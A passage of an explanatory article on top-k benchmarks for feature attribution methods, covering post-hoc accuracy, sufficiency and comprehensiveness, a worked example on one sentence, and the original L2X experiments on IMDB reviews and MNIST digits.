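# Testing feature attribution methods by their top-k words or pixels

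## What does a top-k benchmark of feature attributions do?

A feature attribution method explains one output of a machine-learning model by giving each part of the input a score for how much it mattered. In a text the parts are usually words, and in an image they are pixels or small patches of pixels. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, note that researchers have proposed dozens of these methods over the last decade and that two methods often explain the same output differently. Users therefore need a way to compare methods, and a common one is a top-k benchmark. It keeps only the k highest-scoring words or pixels of each input, or deletes only those, and checks whether the model's prediction changes.

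### From a prediction to a selection

The models in these benchmarks are mostly classifiers, programs that sort inputs into a fixed set of classes. In *Learning to Explain*, Chen, Song and colleagues (2018) explain a classifier's prediction for a film review whose writer found the film "unrealistic, boring and way too long". The classifier takes the words of the review as input and outputs one probability for "positive" and one for "negative". It predicts the label with the higher probability, here "negative", and that probability is its confidence. Similarly, a classifier of handwritten digits takes a small grid of grey values as input, 28 by 28 in the standard dataset, and outputs one probability per digit.

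An attribution for the review is a list of numbers, one per word, called an attribution vector. A high number for "boring" means that, according to the attribution, this word did much to produce the label "negative". This is called instancewise feature attribution because it applies only to this review, and the same word may matter little in another. For an image, the list has one number per pixel, and researchers usually draw it as a heatmap over the picture. *Evaluating the visualization of what a Deep Neural Network has learned* (Samek, Binder and colleagues, 2015) shows an informative heatmap for a handwritten 3, which marks the horizontal bar and also the empty area on the left, where an 8 would have a stroke. A heatmap that covers the whole digit evenly is less useful because it does not show what separates this 3 from an 8 or a 9.

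A top-k benchmark turns an attribution vector into a set of features by sorting the features by score and taking the first k. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, describe this as the most common rule for doing so. Ideally, the selection would be the smallest set of features that gives exactly the same label probabilities as the whole input, which is how *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021) defines the goal of instancewise selection. Benchmarks usually fix k in advance instead and measure how close each method comes to this ideal.

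### The methods under test

Six kinds of method turn up again and again in these comparisons.

Gradient saliency measures how fast the score of a class changes when one pixel changes slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) computed this derivative for all pixels in a single backward pass and ranked the pixels by its absolute value. The absolute value discards the sign, so the ranking does not separate pixels that support the class from pixels that count against it.

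Integrated gradients repairs a weakness of the plain gradient, which is zero wherever the function is flat. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the function $f(x) = 1 - \max(0, 1-x)$ as an example: moving $x$ from 0 to 2 raises the output from 0 to 1, yet the gradient at 2 is zero. Their method starts from a neutral baseline $x'$, such as a black image, moves in a straight line to the input $x$, and adds up the gradients on the way:

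$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

The scores of all features then sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, the difference between the output at the input $x$ and at the baseline $x'$.

Occlusion hides one part of the input at a time. In *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, Zeiler and Fergus (2013) moved a grey square across a photograph and recorded the probability of the correct class at each position. When the square covered a dog's face, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply. In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased single words and scored each by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label. Some words had negative scores because erasing them improved the prediction.

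*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduces LIME, which removes many random sets of words or superpixels (patches of similar neighbouring pixels) from an input and records the classifier's output each time. It then fits a linear model to those outputs, giving more weight to altered inputs that are closer to the original and limiting the number of non-zero coefficients. Each word or superpixel's attribution is its coefficient in the linear model.

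SHAP, from Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, takes over the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among players. Add the features one by one and note how far the output moves when feature $i$ arrives; its Shapley value is the average of that movement over all orders of arrival. Written over subsets $S$ of the full feature set $F$, with $v(S)$ for the expected output when only the features in $S$ are available, this is

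$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq F\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(|F|-|S|-1)!}{|F|!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The number of feature subsets doubles with every added feature, so in practice programs estimate the Shapley values. Kernel SHAP estimates them with a weighted linear regression much like LIME's.

A learned selector is a neural network trained on many inputs to choose the important features of a new one in a single pass. Chen and colleagues train their selector, L2X, alongside a second network that reproduces the classifier's output from the k selected features alone, adjusting both networks to make the reproduction more accurate. After training, explaining an input takes little compute, whereas LIME and Kernel SHAP need thousands of runs of the classifier for each input.

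### The steps of the test

The recipe hardly varies from one benchmark to the next.

1. Train a classifier on a labelled dataset, or take an existing one, and freeze it.
2. Run it on every test input and record the predicted label and the confidence.
3. Apply the attribution method to the same input and label, and take the k highest-scoring features as the selection.
4. Make an altered input by hiding everything except the selection, or by hiding the selection and leaving the rest.
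5. Run the frozen classifier on the altered input, compare the result with step 2, and average over the test set.

Hiding features, or masking, can mean deleting words or replacing features with a fill-in value such as zero, a blur or a special mask token. The comparison does not use the input's true label. If the classifier labels a negative review "positive", the attribution still has to explain the "positive" prediction. Most benchmarks also repeat steps 3 to 5 with randomly selected features. This random baseline matters because some scores are well above zero even for a selection that carries no information about the classifier.

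### The scores, worked on one sentence

Suppose a classifier labels the review "A dull script but wonderful acting" as "positive" with confidence 0.90, and that the confidence becomes 0.89 without "A", 0.94 without "dull", 0.88 without "script", 0.82 without "but", 0.30 without "wonderful" and 0.75 without "acting". Occlusion in its simplest form subtracts each of these new confidences from 0.90, which gives the attribution vector (0.01, −0.04, 0.02, 0.08, 0.60, 0.15). From highest to lowest, the words rank "wonderful", "acting", "but", "script", "A", "dull". With k = 2, the selection is "wonderful" and "acting".

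The table lists the confidence in "positive" as the top-ranked words are added or removed one at a time. All the numbers are invented.

| Top words | Kept alone | Confidence | Left after removal | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (empty) | 0.50 | A dull script but wonderful acting | 0.90 |
| 1 | wonderful | 0.80 | A dull script but acting | 0.30 |
| 2 | wonderful acting | 0.84 | A dull script but | 0.20 |
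| 3 | but wonderful acting | 0.88 | A dull script | 0.10 |
| 4 | script but wonderful acting | 0.90 | A dull | 0.10 |
| 5 | A script but wonderful acting | 0.94 | dull | 0.10 |
| 6 | A dull script but wonderful acting | 0.90 | (empty) | 0.50 |

Post-hoc accuracy, which Chen and colleagues introduced for film reviews and digits, is the share of inputs that keep their label when the classifier receives only the selection. Write $\hat y(x)$ for the predicted label, $x_S$ for the input with only the selection $S$ visible, and $N$ for the number of test inputs:

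$$\text{post-hoc accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat y(x^{(n)}_{S}) = \hat y(x^{(n)})\bigr]$$

The bracket equals 1 when the two labels match and 0 otherwise. "Wonderful acting" gets 0.84 for "positive", so the label stays the same and the sentence counts as 1. It would also count as 1 at a confidence of 0.51. With two classes, the floor for the score can be well above 0. If the classifier called every masked review "positive", and half of the full reviews were positive, the score would be 0.5.

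Two further scores use the confidence itself. DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark of seven text datasets in which people have marked the supporting passages, define them as follows. Let $f$ be the confidence in the label predicted for the full input; the label stays fixed when $f$ is applied to altered inputs. Let $x_{\setminus S}$ be the input without the selection. Then

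$$\text{sufficiency} = f(x) - f(x_S), \qquad \text{comprehensiveness} = f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S})$$

Sufficiency is the confidence lost when only the selection remains, so lower is better. In the example it is 0.90 − 0.84 = 0.06. Comprehensiveness is the confidence lost when the selection is removed, so higher is better. In the example it is 0.90 − 0.20 = 0.70. Either score can be negative. Keeping the top five words gives a sufficiency of −0.04, because this removes only "dull", which had lowered the confidence.

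Suppose the selected words are instead "A" and "script", a poor choice. If those two words alone give 0.48 for "positive", the label flips, the sentence counts 0 towards post-hoc accuracy, and sufficiency is 0.42. If the sentence without them still gives 0.87, comprehensiveness is only 0.03. All three scores are better for "wonderful" and "acting", but Shanklin and colleagues show that sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Picking two words at random would do better on average than "A" and "script", because five of the fifteen possible pairs contain "wonderful".

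Each of these numbers depends on the choice of k, and one remedy is to average over many values of it. Zhou and Shah (2022), in *The Solvability of Interpretability Evaluation Metrics*, use every value from zero to the length $L$ of the input. With $S_l$ for the top $l$ words,

$$\overline{\text{suff}} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{S_l})\bigr], \qquad \overline{\text{comp}} = \frac{1}{L+1}\sum_{l=0}^{L}\bigl[f(x) - f(x_{\setminus S_l})\bigr]$$

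For the six-word sentence, the seven differences average 0.08 for sufficiency and 0.59 for comprehensiveness. DeYoung and colleagues use a coarser version with the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50 per cent of the words. Random rankings also score above zero on real data. On short film-review sentences, Zhou and Shah report an average comprehensiveness of 0.218 for random rankings, compared with 0.682 for LIME.

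Work on images more often reports insertion and deletion curves, which Petsiuk, Das and Saenko proposed in *RISE* (2018). The deletion curve plots the model's confidence against the fraction of pixels removed, most important first, and a small area under it is good. The insertion curve plots the confidence as the pixels return in the same order to an empty or blurred canvas, and a large area is good. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) mentions studies that stop the curves early, after 3.6, 30 or 50 per cent of the pixels.

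The two "Confidence" columns of the table are an insertion curve and a deletion curve for the sentence. If the area under each curve is the average of its seven heights, the insertion score is 0.82 and the deletion score is 0.31. The insertion score equals the confidence on the full input, 0.90, minus the averaged sufficiency, and the deletion score equals 0.90 minus the averaged comprehensiveness. With the same steps and masking, every input follows this relation with its own full-input confidence, so the curves and the averaged scores rank attributions for that input identically. In practice the masking often differs. For example, Petsiuk and colleagues insert pixels into a blurred image but delete them by setting them to a constant value.

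These scores depend only on the order of the attributions, not their size. Changing the attribution of "wonderful" from 0.60 to 0.16 would change nothing in the table, and with a single fixed k, even the order within the top k doesn't matter. A method that ranks words well but badly misjudges how much each contributed can still get a perfect score.

### Why a change in prediction stands in for correctness

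We can check a classifier's predictions against the labels people gave the reviews, but no such labels exist for attributions. We can inspect every weight of a trained network, but the weights don't list the words that mattered for a given review, and a person who could work out that list from the weights wouldn't need an attribution method. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, conclude from this that people can't judge whether an explanation is true to the model or provide labels for judging it.

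Knowing the function completely would not always settle which features mattered either. Sundararajan and colleagues consider the function $\min(x_1, x_2)$ with a baseline of zero for both features and the input $x_1 = 1$, $x_2 = 3$. Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, because $x_1$ is the smaller feature along the straight line from baseline to input. The Shapley value gives each feature half the credit, because the output rises only when the second feature is added, and each feature is added second in half of the orders. Both methods use respectable definitions of "mattered", and Sundararajan and colleagues call a preference for one over the other somewhat subjective.

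A top-k benchmark therefore tests a consequence of importance. If the selected words mattered, removing them should change the prediction, and keeping them should preserve it. This is reasonable, but it relies on assumptions. Jacovi and Goldberg point out that all tests of this kind assume the parts of an input contribute independently of each other. That assumption can fail, as in Zhou and Shah's example sentence, "This movie is great, superb and beautiful." Deleting any one of the three adjectives barely changes the prediction, because the other two still support it, so with k = 1 even a sensible attribution scores very low on comprehensiveness. With k = 3 the same attribution could score very well.

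The test also assumes that the classifier treats altered inputs much as it treats ordinary ones. An image with a few hundred pixels blanked out may look like nothing in the training data, and Sundararajan and colleagues point out that the classifier's score may drop for that reason alone. They could think of no empirical test that would separate the effects of altering the data from faults in the model or the attribution method, so they turned to mathematical axioms instead. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes evaluating faithfulness as an open problem, with proxies that rest on different assumptions and conclusions that can vary across tasks and models. A top-k score is best read as a measurement of the attribution, the classifier and the masking together.

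### Faithfulness and human judgement

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the classifier does on the input being explained. It is separate from plausibility, Jacovi and Goldberg's term for how convincing the explanation looks to people.

The difference between explaining the subject and explaining the classifier is clearest when the classifier has learned to rely on irrelevant features. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94 per cent accuracy on held-out posts. For one post, LIME gave high weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", words with no bearing on religion. "Posting" appeared in 22 per cent of the training examples, and 99 per cent of those were in the atheism class. The explanation makes no sense as an account of religion, but it is probably right about the classifier, and it is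 useful because it exposes the fault. Petsiuk and colleagues raise the same issue for images. They argue that if a network recognises cars partly by the road beneath them, a test that rewards heatmaps for staying inside a human-drawn box around the car will penalise the heatmap that correctly marks the road.

For this reason Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human ratings or human-marked answers in any test of faithfulness. They are equally wary of tests that measure how well people perform when given an explanation. A system could highlight random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the classifier when content words were highlighted, and would make better decisions, even though the highlights would not show how the classifier reached its output.

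Top-k scores meet the first of these demands, since they need only the classifier and its altered inputs, and they can rank methods differently from human agreement. DeYoung and colleagues measured both on film reviews, comparing LIME with attention weights, the internal weights that many text networks use to combine information from different words. Attention agreed better with the passages that people had marked, scoring 0.417 against 0.280 for LIME, where 1 is perfect agreement. LIME scored higher on comprehensiveness, at 0.187 against 0.129, and the two were almost level on sufficiency, at 0.093 and 0.097.

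## How was the test first run on film reviews and handwritten digits?

Chen and colleagues first used post-hoc accuracy to measure how good the selections of their new method were. They posted the paper, *Learning to Explain*, in February 2018 and published it later that year at ICML, a large machine-learning conference. The method, L2X, is a learned selector, and they computed its post-hoc accuracy for the words of film reviews, for whole sentences and for patches of handwritten digits. L2X's training target is very close to the test, which helps explain the results.

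### The quantity L2X maximises

A good selection, for Chen and colleagues, is one from which the classifier's output could be guessed. They measure this with mutual information, which expresses how far knowing one random quantity reduces uncertainty about another:

$$I(X;Y) = \mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{p(X,Y)}{p(X)\,p(Y)}\right]$$

It is zero when the two quantities are independent. Here $X$ is a random input and $Y$ is a label drawn with the probabilities that the classifier outputs for that input, written $P_m(Y \mid x)$. With $X_S$ for the values of the selected features, L2X looks for a selection rule $\mathcal{E}$ that solves

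$$\max_{\mathcal{E}}\; I(X_S; Y) \quad \text{where } S \sim \mathcal{E}(X) \text{ and } |S| = k$$

Chen and colleagues prove that the best rule treats each input separately. For an input $x$, it picks the set $S$ that minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_m\left[\log\frac{1}{P_m(Y\mid x_S)} \,\Big|\, x\right]$$

where the average runs over labels drawn from the classifier's output on the full input. In information theory, an efficient code spends $\log_2(1/q)$ bits on an event it expects with probability $q$. Chen, Song and colleagues (2018), in *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, a follow-up by the same four researchers, accordingly describe the expression as the expected number of bits needed to encode the classifier's output from the selected features.

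In an invented example, the classifier labelled the review "A dull script but wonderful acting" as "positive" with confidence 0.90. Given only the words "wonderful acting", its confidence in "positive" was 0.84. If we use that as the probability given the selection, the cross-entropy is $0.9\log_2(1/0.84) + 0.1\log_2(1/0.16)$, or about 0.49 bits. The poor selection of "A" and "script" gave 0.48, for a cross-entropy of 1.05 bits. The minimum is 0.47 bits, for a selection that gives exactly 0.90.

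The goal is therefore to reproduce the model's output, and extra confidence doesn't help. In the example, keeping the top five words raised the confidence from 0.90 to 0.94, which improves sufficiency but puts the expected code length slightly above its minimum. For users who care only about the predicted class, *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* offers a variant that treats the predicted label as certain. Under that variant, 0.94 is better than 0.90.

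The objective also scores features as a set. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* illustrates why this matters with a review that begins "It is not heartwarming or entertaining." On its own, "not" has no positive or negative sentiment, so its score would be near zero, but next to "heartwarming" it reverses the meaning. LIME and Kernel SHAP approximate the classifier as a sum of separate contributions, whereas L2X does not impose that form.

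### A second network for partly hidden inputs

The difficulty is that nobody has $P_m(Y \mid x_S)$. The classifier outputs probabilities for a whole review, and it has no output for "a review of which we know only these ten words". Chen and colleagues get around this with a lower bound. They first rewrite the mutual information as

$$I(X_S;Y) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P_m(Y\mid X_S)\bigr] + \text{const}$$

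The constant is the uncertainty about the label before any feature is known, and the choice of features cannot change it. Now replace the unknown distribution with any other distribution $Q_S$ over the labels. Jensen's inequality gives

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[\log P_m(Y\mid X_S)\bigr] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\bigl[\log Q_S(Y\mid X_S)\bigr]$$

with equality only when the two distributions match. In coding terms, a code built on the wrong probabilities wastes bits on average. Whatever $Q$ is, the right-hand side plus the constant never exceeds the true mutual information. Training can therefore raise the right-hand side by improving both the selection rule and $Q$.

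In principle, $Q$ needs a separate distribution for every possible selection. There are about $2.6 \times 10^{19}$ ways to choose 10 positions out of 400, so L2X uses one neural network, $g_\alpha$, for all of them. The network takes an input of the normal size, with every unselected feature set to zero, and outputs a probability for each class. For text, L2X zeroes the embedding of each unselected word, which is the list of numbers that represents the word inside the network.

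*Explaining by Removing* (2020), which puts many attribution methods into one framework, describes $g_\alpha$ as a surrogate for the original classifier. According to the paper, L2X can be interpreted in terms of mutual information only if the surrogate outputs the exact label probabilities given the selected features. A small trained network will generally only approximate them, so in practice L2X maximises a lower bound that may be noticeably below the mutual information.

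Training and testing also differ in which model receives the selection. L2X trains its selector to help $g_\alpha$, but post-hoc accuracy is measured by feeding the selection to the original classifier. That classifier was trained only on complete reviews, so it could misclassify a selection that is informative enough for $g_\alpha$.

### Making the choice of k features trainable

The selector is another network, which outputs one weight per feature for each input. Picking the k largest weights makes it hard to train by gradient descent. A tiny change in a weight usually doesn't change which features are picked, so the gradient doesn't show which way to adjust the weight.

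Chen and colleagues use the Gumbel-softmax trick, which replaces the hard choice with a smooth, random one. Suppose the selector's weights give feature $i$ the probability $p_i$. Draw a number $u_i$ uniformly between 0 and 1 for each feature and compute the noise term $G_i = -\log(-\log u_i)$. If we add $G_i$ to $\log p_i$ and take the feature with the largest sum, feature $i$ wins with probability exactly $p_i$. The trick is to replace "take the largest" with a softmax, a function that turns the sums into positive shares adding up to 1:

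$$C_i = \frac{\exp\{(\log p_i + G_i)/\tau\}}{\sum_{j}\exp\{(\log p_j + G_j)/\tau\}}$$

The temperature $\tau$ controls how close this comes to a hard choice. Suppose three words have probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, and their noise terms are 0.2, 1.5 and −0.3. At $\tau = 1$, the shares are about 0.34, 0.62 and 0.03. At $\tau = 0.1$, the value used in all of the L2X experiments, they are about 0.002, 0.998 and 0. The second word is almost fully selected, but the shares change smoothly with the selector's weights, so gradients can flow back to those weights.

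This picks one feature. To pick k of them, L2X draws k such vectors independently and takes, for each feature, the largest of its k shares. The result is a soft mask $V$ with values between 0 and 1. Two draws can land on the same feature, so the mask marks at most k features and sometimes fewer. Multiplying the input by the mask, feature by feature, gives the partly hidden input for $g_\alpha$, and the full training problem is

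$$\max_{\alpha,\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{X,\zeta}\Bigl[\sum_{y} P_m(y\mid X)\,\log g_\alpha\bigl(V(\theta,\zeta)\odot X,\; y\bigr)\Bigr]$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the selector's weights, $\alpha$ for those of the second network, $\zeta$ for the random noise and $\odot$ for the multiplication. Each training step needs only a batch of unlabelled inputs and the classifier's output probabilities for them, so L2X works on any classifier that can be run, even without access to its internal weights.

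After training, the noise and the second network are no longer used. The selector processes each new input once and selects the k features with the largest weights. The weights also form an attribution vector, though the selector is trained only to find k features that are useful together. Chen and colleagues let the user choose k.

Because the selector learns from many inputs, its attribution for one review also depends on the other reviews in its training set. LIME instead fits a new linear model to each input. Chen and colleagues present L2X's use of the distribution of inputs as a strength. However, two selectors trained on different reviews can explain the same prediction of the same classifier differently.

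### Three classifiers and their sizes

The film reviews come from IMDB, the online film database. The dataset holds 50,000 reviews labelled positive or negative, half for training and half for testing. The reviews average 231 words. Chen and colleagues made each one 400 words long by cutting longer reviews and adding placeholders, called padding, to shorter ones.

The first classifier is a small convolutional network. It represents each word by 50 numbers and applies 250 filters, or pattern detectors, to every run of three neighbouring words. A max-pooling layer then keeps the strongest responses, and a hidden layer of 250 units leads to the output. These widths determine the number of weights beyond the word embeddings, assuming that pooling leaves one value per filter and that the output layer has one unit per class:

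| Layer | Calculation | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| Convolution | 3 × 50 × 250 + 250 | 37,750 |
| Hidden layer | 250 × 250 + 250 | 62,750 |
| Output | 250 × 2 + 2 | 502 |
| Total | | 101,002 |

The total fits a figure in *Greedy Attack and Gumbel Attack*, where Yang, Chen and colleagues (2018) attacked a network of the same design by changing single words. They list 351,002 weights in all, and the remaining 250,000 are exactly enough for a vocabulary of 5,000 words with 50 numbers each. The classifier was right on 90 per cent of test reviews, while the best systems of the time reached about 94 per cent. L2X had to explain each prediction with ten words.

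In the second experiment, the features were whole sentences, and L2X had to pick one. The classifier was a hierarchical LSTM, made of two LSTMs, which are networks that process a sequence step by step and keep a memory of earlier steps. The first turned the words of each sentence into 100 numbers, and the second combined the sentences of the review. Chen and colleagues padded each review to 15 sentences. With 100-number word embeddings, each standard LSTM has 4 × (100 × 100 + 100 × 100 + 100) = 80,400 weights, so the two together with a small output layer have about 161,000. This classifier also reached about 90 per cent accuracy.

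The digits come from MNIST, the standard dataset of handwritten digits. Chen and colleagues kept only the 3s and 8s, with 11,982 images for training and 1,984 for testing. They divided each 28-by-28-pixel image into 49 patches of 4 by 4 pixels. The selection was four patches, or about 8 per cent of the image. The classifier has two convolutional layers, with 8 and 16 filters, and a final linear layer. If that layer outputs the two classes directly, the network has 4,000 to 5,000 weights, depending on how it treats the edges of the image. The classifier was right on 99.7 per cent of test images.

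All three are two-class problems, and all three networks are tiny by today's standards.

### How many labels survived

Chen and colleagues hid a word by replacing it with padding. *L-Shapley and C-Shapley* calls this a plug-in estimate because it substitutes a fixed reference value for whatever is missing. The alternative is to fill the gap with values from many other inputs and average the classifier's outputs. The plug-in estimate takes less computing and, according to the paper, works well when a suitable reference value exists. Padding is a natural candidate because the average review already contained a lot of it, although ten scattered words among 390 padding tokens still look very different from a short review.

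For digits, hidden pixels are set to zero, the black of the background, so the image is the same whether an empty patch is hidden or kept. The empty area to the left of a 3, where an 8 would have a stroke, may be good evidence for "3", but including it in a selection has no benefit.

The table gives the final results, which Chen (2019), in *Towards Interpretability and Robustness of Machine Learning Models*, his doctoral thesis, reports for L2X.

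| Experiment | Selection | Possible selections | Classifier's accuracy | Post-hoc accuracy | Human accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, words | 10 of 400 | 2.6 × 10¹⁹ | 90% | 0.908 | 0.844 |
| Reviews, sentences | 1 of 15 | 15 | about 90% | 0.849 | 0.774 |
| Digits 3 and 8 | 4 of 49 | 211,876 | 99.7% | 0.958 | not measured |

On the 25,000 test reviews, a post-hoc accuracy of 0.908 means that about 22,700 kept their label when the classifier received only ten words. About 2,300 changed. For the digits, roughly 83 of the 1,984 images changed label. (For sentences, the text of the thesis gives 84.4 per cent, but its table has 0.849, as does the original paper.)

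These figures are high for such small selections, but Chen and colleagues report no random baseline or error bars. With positive and negative reviews about equally common, the floor is about 0.5. Ten random words could score higher, because some would carry sentiment by chance. We therefore can't tell from these results how much of the 0.908 comes from choosing the words well.

An even better comparison for the sentence test would have been the highest score any method could reach. There are only 15 possible selections per review, so one could find this maximum by running the classifier on every sentence alone and calculating the share of reviews in which at least one sentence preserves the label. If the maximum were 0.86, L2X's 0.849 would be nearly perfect, but if it were 0.99, L2X would be missing a sentence that preserves the label in about one review out of seven.

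### The comparison with other methods

In the conference paper and in Chen's thesis, the table of results on real data includes only L2X. Both compare it with LIME, SHAP and the other methods only on synthetic data, where the researchers know which features matter. The published figures therefore show that ten words can be enough to preserve a prediction, but not whether LIME or SHAP would have found ten equally good words.

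The version from February 2018 did include that comparison. Besides LIME, Kernel SHAP and gradient saliency, it tested a method that Chen and colleagues call Taylor, which multiplies the gradient by the input and ranks features by the absolute value. Its post-hoc accuracies were:

| | L2X | Taylor | Saliency | SHAP | LIME |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 10 words | 0.868 | 0.844 | 0.839 | 0.702 | 0.676 |
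| Reviews, 1 sentence | 0.849 | 0.818 | 0.621 | 0.659 | 0.736 |
| Digits, 4 patches | 0.958 | 0.941 | 0.759 | 0.631 | 0.581 |

L2X comes first in every row, but it leads Taylor by only 0.017 to 0.031. Taylor needs no training, just one gradient per input.

The first L2X figure is also 0.040 lower than the later 0.908. In February the selector for words was a stack of three convolutional layers, which assign a weight to each word based on its close neighbours. The selector in Chen's thesis, taken from the work with Yang, adds a component that summarises the whole review and combines the two before assigning weights. If the new design explains the rise, a better selector network changed the score by more than the original gap between L2X and Taylor, so the ranking of the two methods partly reflects how much work went into the selector.

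SHAP and LIME trail far behind on words and digits, but their low scores may reflect noisy estimates more than a flaw in the Shapley value itself. Chen and colleagues ran both methods with their default number of samples in all experiments. In *L-Shapley and C-Shapley*, they warn that sampling-based estimates of Shapley values can vary a lot when there are few samples, and that inputs with many features may need a prohibitive number. A review with 400 positions is such an input. Noise is a weaker explanation for digits, which have only 49 patches, yet LIME's 0.581 and SHAP's 0.631 are not far above the 0.5 that a constant label would give.

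The February version had another score as well, variational mutual information. It applies the idea behind L2X's objective to the original classifier:

$$\text{VMI} = \hat{\mathbb{E}}\left[\sum_{y} P_m(y\mid X)\,\log\frac{P_m(y\mid \tilde X_S)}{\hat P_m(y)}\right]$$

$\tilde X_S$ is the masked input and $\hat P_m(y)$ is the classifier's average probability for label $y$ over the test set. The score is high when the selection recovers the classifier's probabilities much better than this average does. L2X again scored highest, with 0.222 for words, 0.287 for sentences and 0.564 for digits. On words, SHAP scored 0.0013 and LIME 0.0032, so their selections gave almost no improvement over the average.

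The two scores sometimes rank the other methods differently. On sentences, Taylor had higher post-hoc accuracy than LIME (0.818 versus 0.736), but LIME had higher variational mutual information (0.147 versus 0.102). Post-hoc accuracy counts a changed label as one error however confident the classifier is, while the logarithm in variational mutual information gives confident errors a large penalty. Taylor's selections may have changed fewer labels but produced worse probabilities.

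The conference paper and the thesis omit this score and keep post-hoc accuracy. Anyone who wants to repeat the comparison with the later selector can start from *L2X*, the code the researchers released for replicating their experiments.

### What crowd workers made of the selected words

Chen and colleagues also tested the selections on people. On Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays workers for small tasks, they showed workers the ten words selected from a review and asked for the review's sentiment. They kept selected words together on the screen if they were next to each other in the review, so that "not good at all" still read as a phrase. In the sentence experiment, workers saw the one selected sentence. Several workers judged each review, and the researchers averaged their answers.

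Human accuracy is the share of 500 test reviews for which the workers' answer matched the classifier's label, whether or not that label was correct. One published example is a scathing review that calls a Bollywood film a "parasite of Hollywood". The classifier wrongly labelled it "positive", so a worker's answer also had to be "positive" to match.

Some selections came out as "neutral", either because the words carried no sentiment or because positive and negative words balanced out. Chen and colleagues write that they put these reviews in neither class when computing accuracy, which could mean that they dropped them or counted them as mismatches. The choice could make a large difference for a method that often picks words without sentiment. They probably counted them as mismatches, because the eleven different human-accuracy figures in the paper and the thesis each correspond to a whole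 number of reviews out of 500. That would be unlikely if the number of reviews had varied with the neutral answers. If so, the workers matched the classifier on 422 of 500 reviews when shown ten words and on 387 when shown one sentence.

It also means that this score can fall below 50 per cent. LIME's 0.56 on words may come largely from neutral answers, whereas post-hoc accuracy would have forced a choice between two labels.

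For the test, Chen and colleagues explicitly assume that the key words convey an attitude towards the film, so a person can infer the sentiment from them. They take the agreement between human accuracy and post-hoc accuracy as partial support for this assumption. In the February version, the two scores ranked the five methods identically on words, and on sentences the rankings differed only in the order of LIME and SHAP.

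Human accuracy is high only if the selection is informative about the classifier and the classifier relies on words that people would also rely on. Only the first condition concerns faithfulness. The second is a reasonable assumption for film reviews, but that is because of the task, not the explanation method. It can fail, as it did for the classifier that detected atheism from the word "Posting". A selection that correctly contained "Posting" would preserve that classifier's label but give a worker no basis for inferring it.

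Chen goes further in the thesis and notes that 84.4 per cent from ten words is higher than the 83.3 per cent that people achieved on full reviews. The second figure comes from a different task, in which Yang and colleagues compared the majority vote of three workers with the true label, not the classifier's. They also used 200 reviews that both of their attack methods had caused to be misclassified by changing words, so the reviews were not typical. A difference of about one percentage point between two such different tests is no evidence that people judge a review better from ten words than from the whole text.

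## Which datasets, classifiers and values of k have later benchmarks used?

Most later papers on learned selectors used much the same test as L2X, with ten words per IMDB review, a small classifier and post-hoc accuracy as the main score. Other studies used longer texts, photographs and larger classifiers, and since 2025 several have tested attributions on language models with billions of weights. In most of these studies the newly proposed method scored highest, and some of the tasks are so easy that randomly chosen words do well.

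### A penalty for informative leftovers

L2X looks for a selection from which the classifier's output is easy to guess, but many different selections may meet that goal equally well. Liang, Bai and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Infidelity Learning for Model Interpretation*, added a second goal: the output should be hard to guess from the features left out. With $X_{\bar S}$ for the unselected features, their selector aims for

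$$\max_S\; I(X_S;Y) - I(X_{\bar S};Y)$$

Training uses two networks that predict the classifier's output, one from the selected words, as in L2X, and the other from the remaining words. Both learn to predict as accurately as they can. The selector is then adjusted to improve the first network's predictions and worsen the second's. It also receives the classifier's output for the full review, so it has the label that the selected words must support.

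With ten words per IMDB review, this method reached a post-hoc accuracy of 98.5 per cent. VIBI, a close relative of L2X, reached 90.8, LIME 89.8 and L2X 89.2. When the ten selected words were removed, the classifier kept its label on 59 per cent of reviews, against at least 80 per cent for every other method. Much of this advantage came from the penalty, without which post-hoc accuracy fell to 78.3 per cent, below both LIME and L2X.

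The new selector did not lead on every image task. Gradient × Input, which Chen and colleagues had called Taylor, was best at telling 3s from 8s by 25 of the 784 pixels, scoring 99.45 per cent against the new selector's 99.04. Liang and colleagues had set half of the 1,984 test images aside for tuning, so the gap is about four images out of 992. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale images of clothing, the task was to separate pullovers from coats by 64 pixels. INFD, which fits its attributions to the effects of noise added to the input, preserved every label, while the new selector preserved 97.8 per cent. The new selector led again on photographs of gorillas and zebras, scoring 83 per cent with 10 per cent of the pixels, against 78 for L2X and VIBI.

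### One network in place of many linear models

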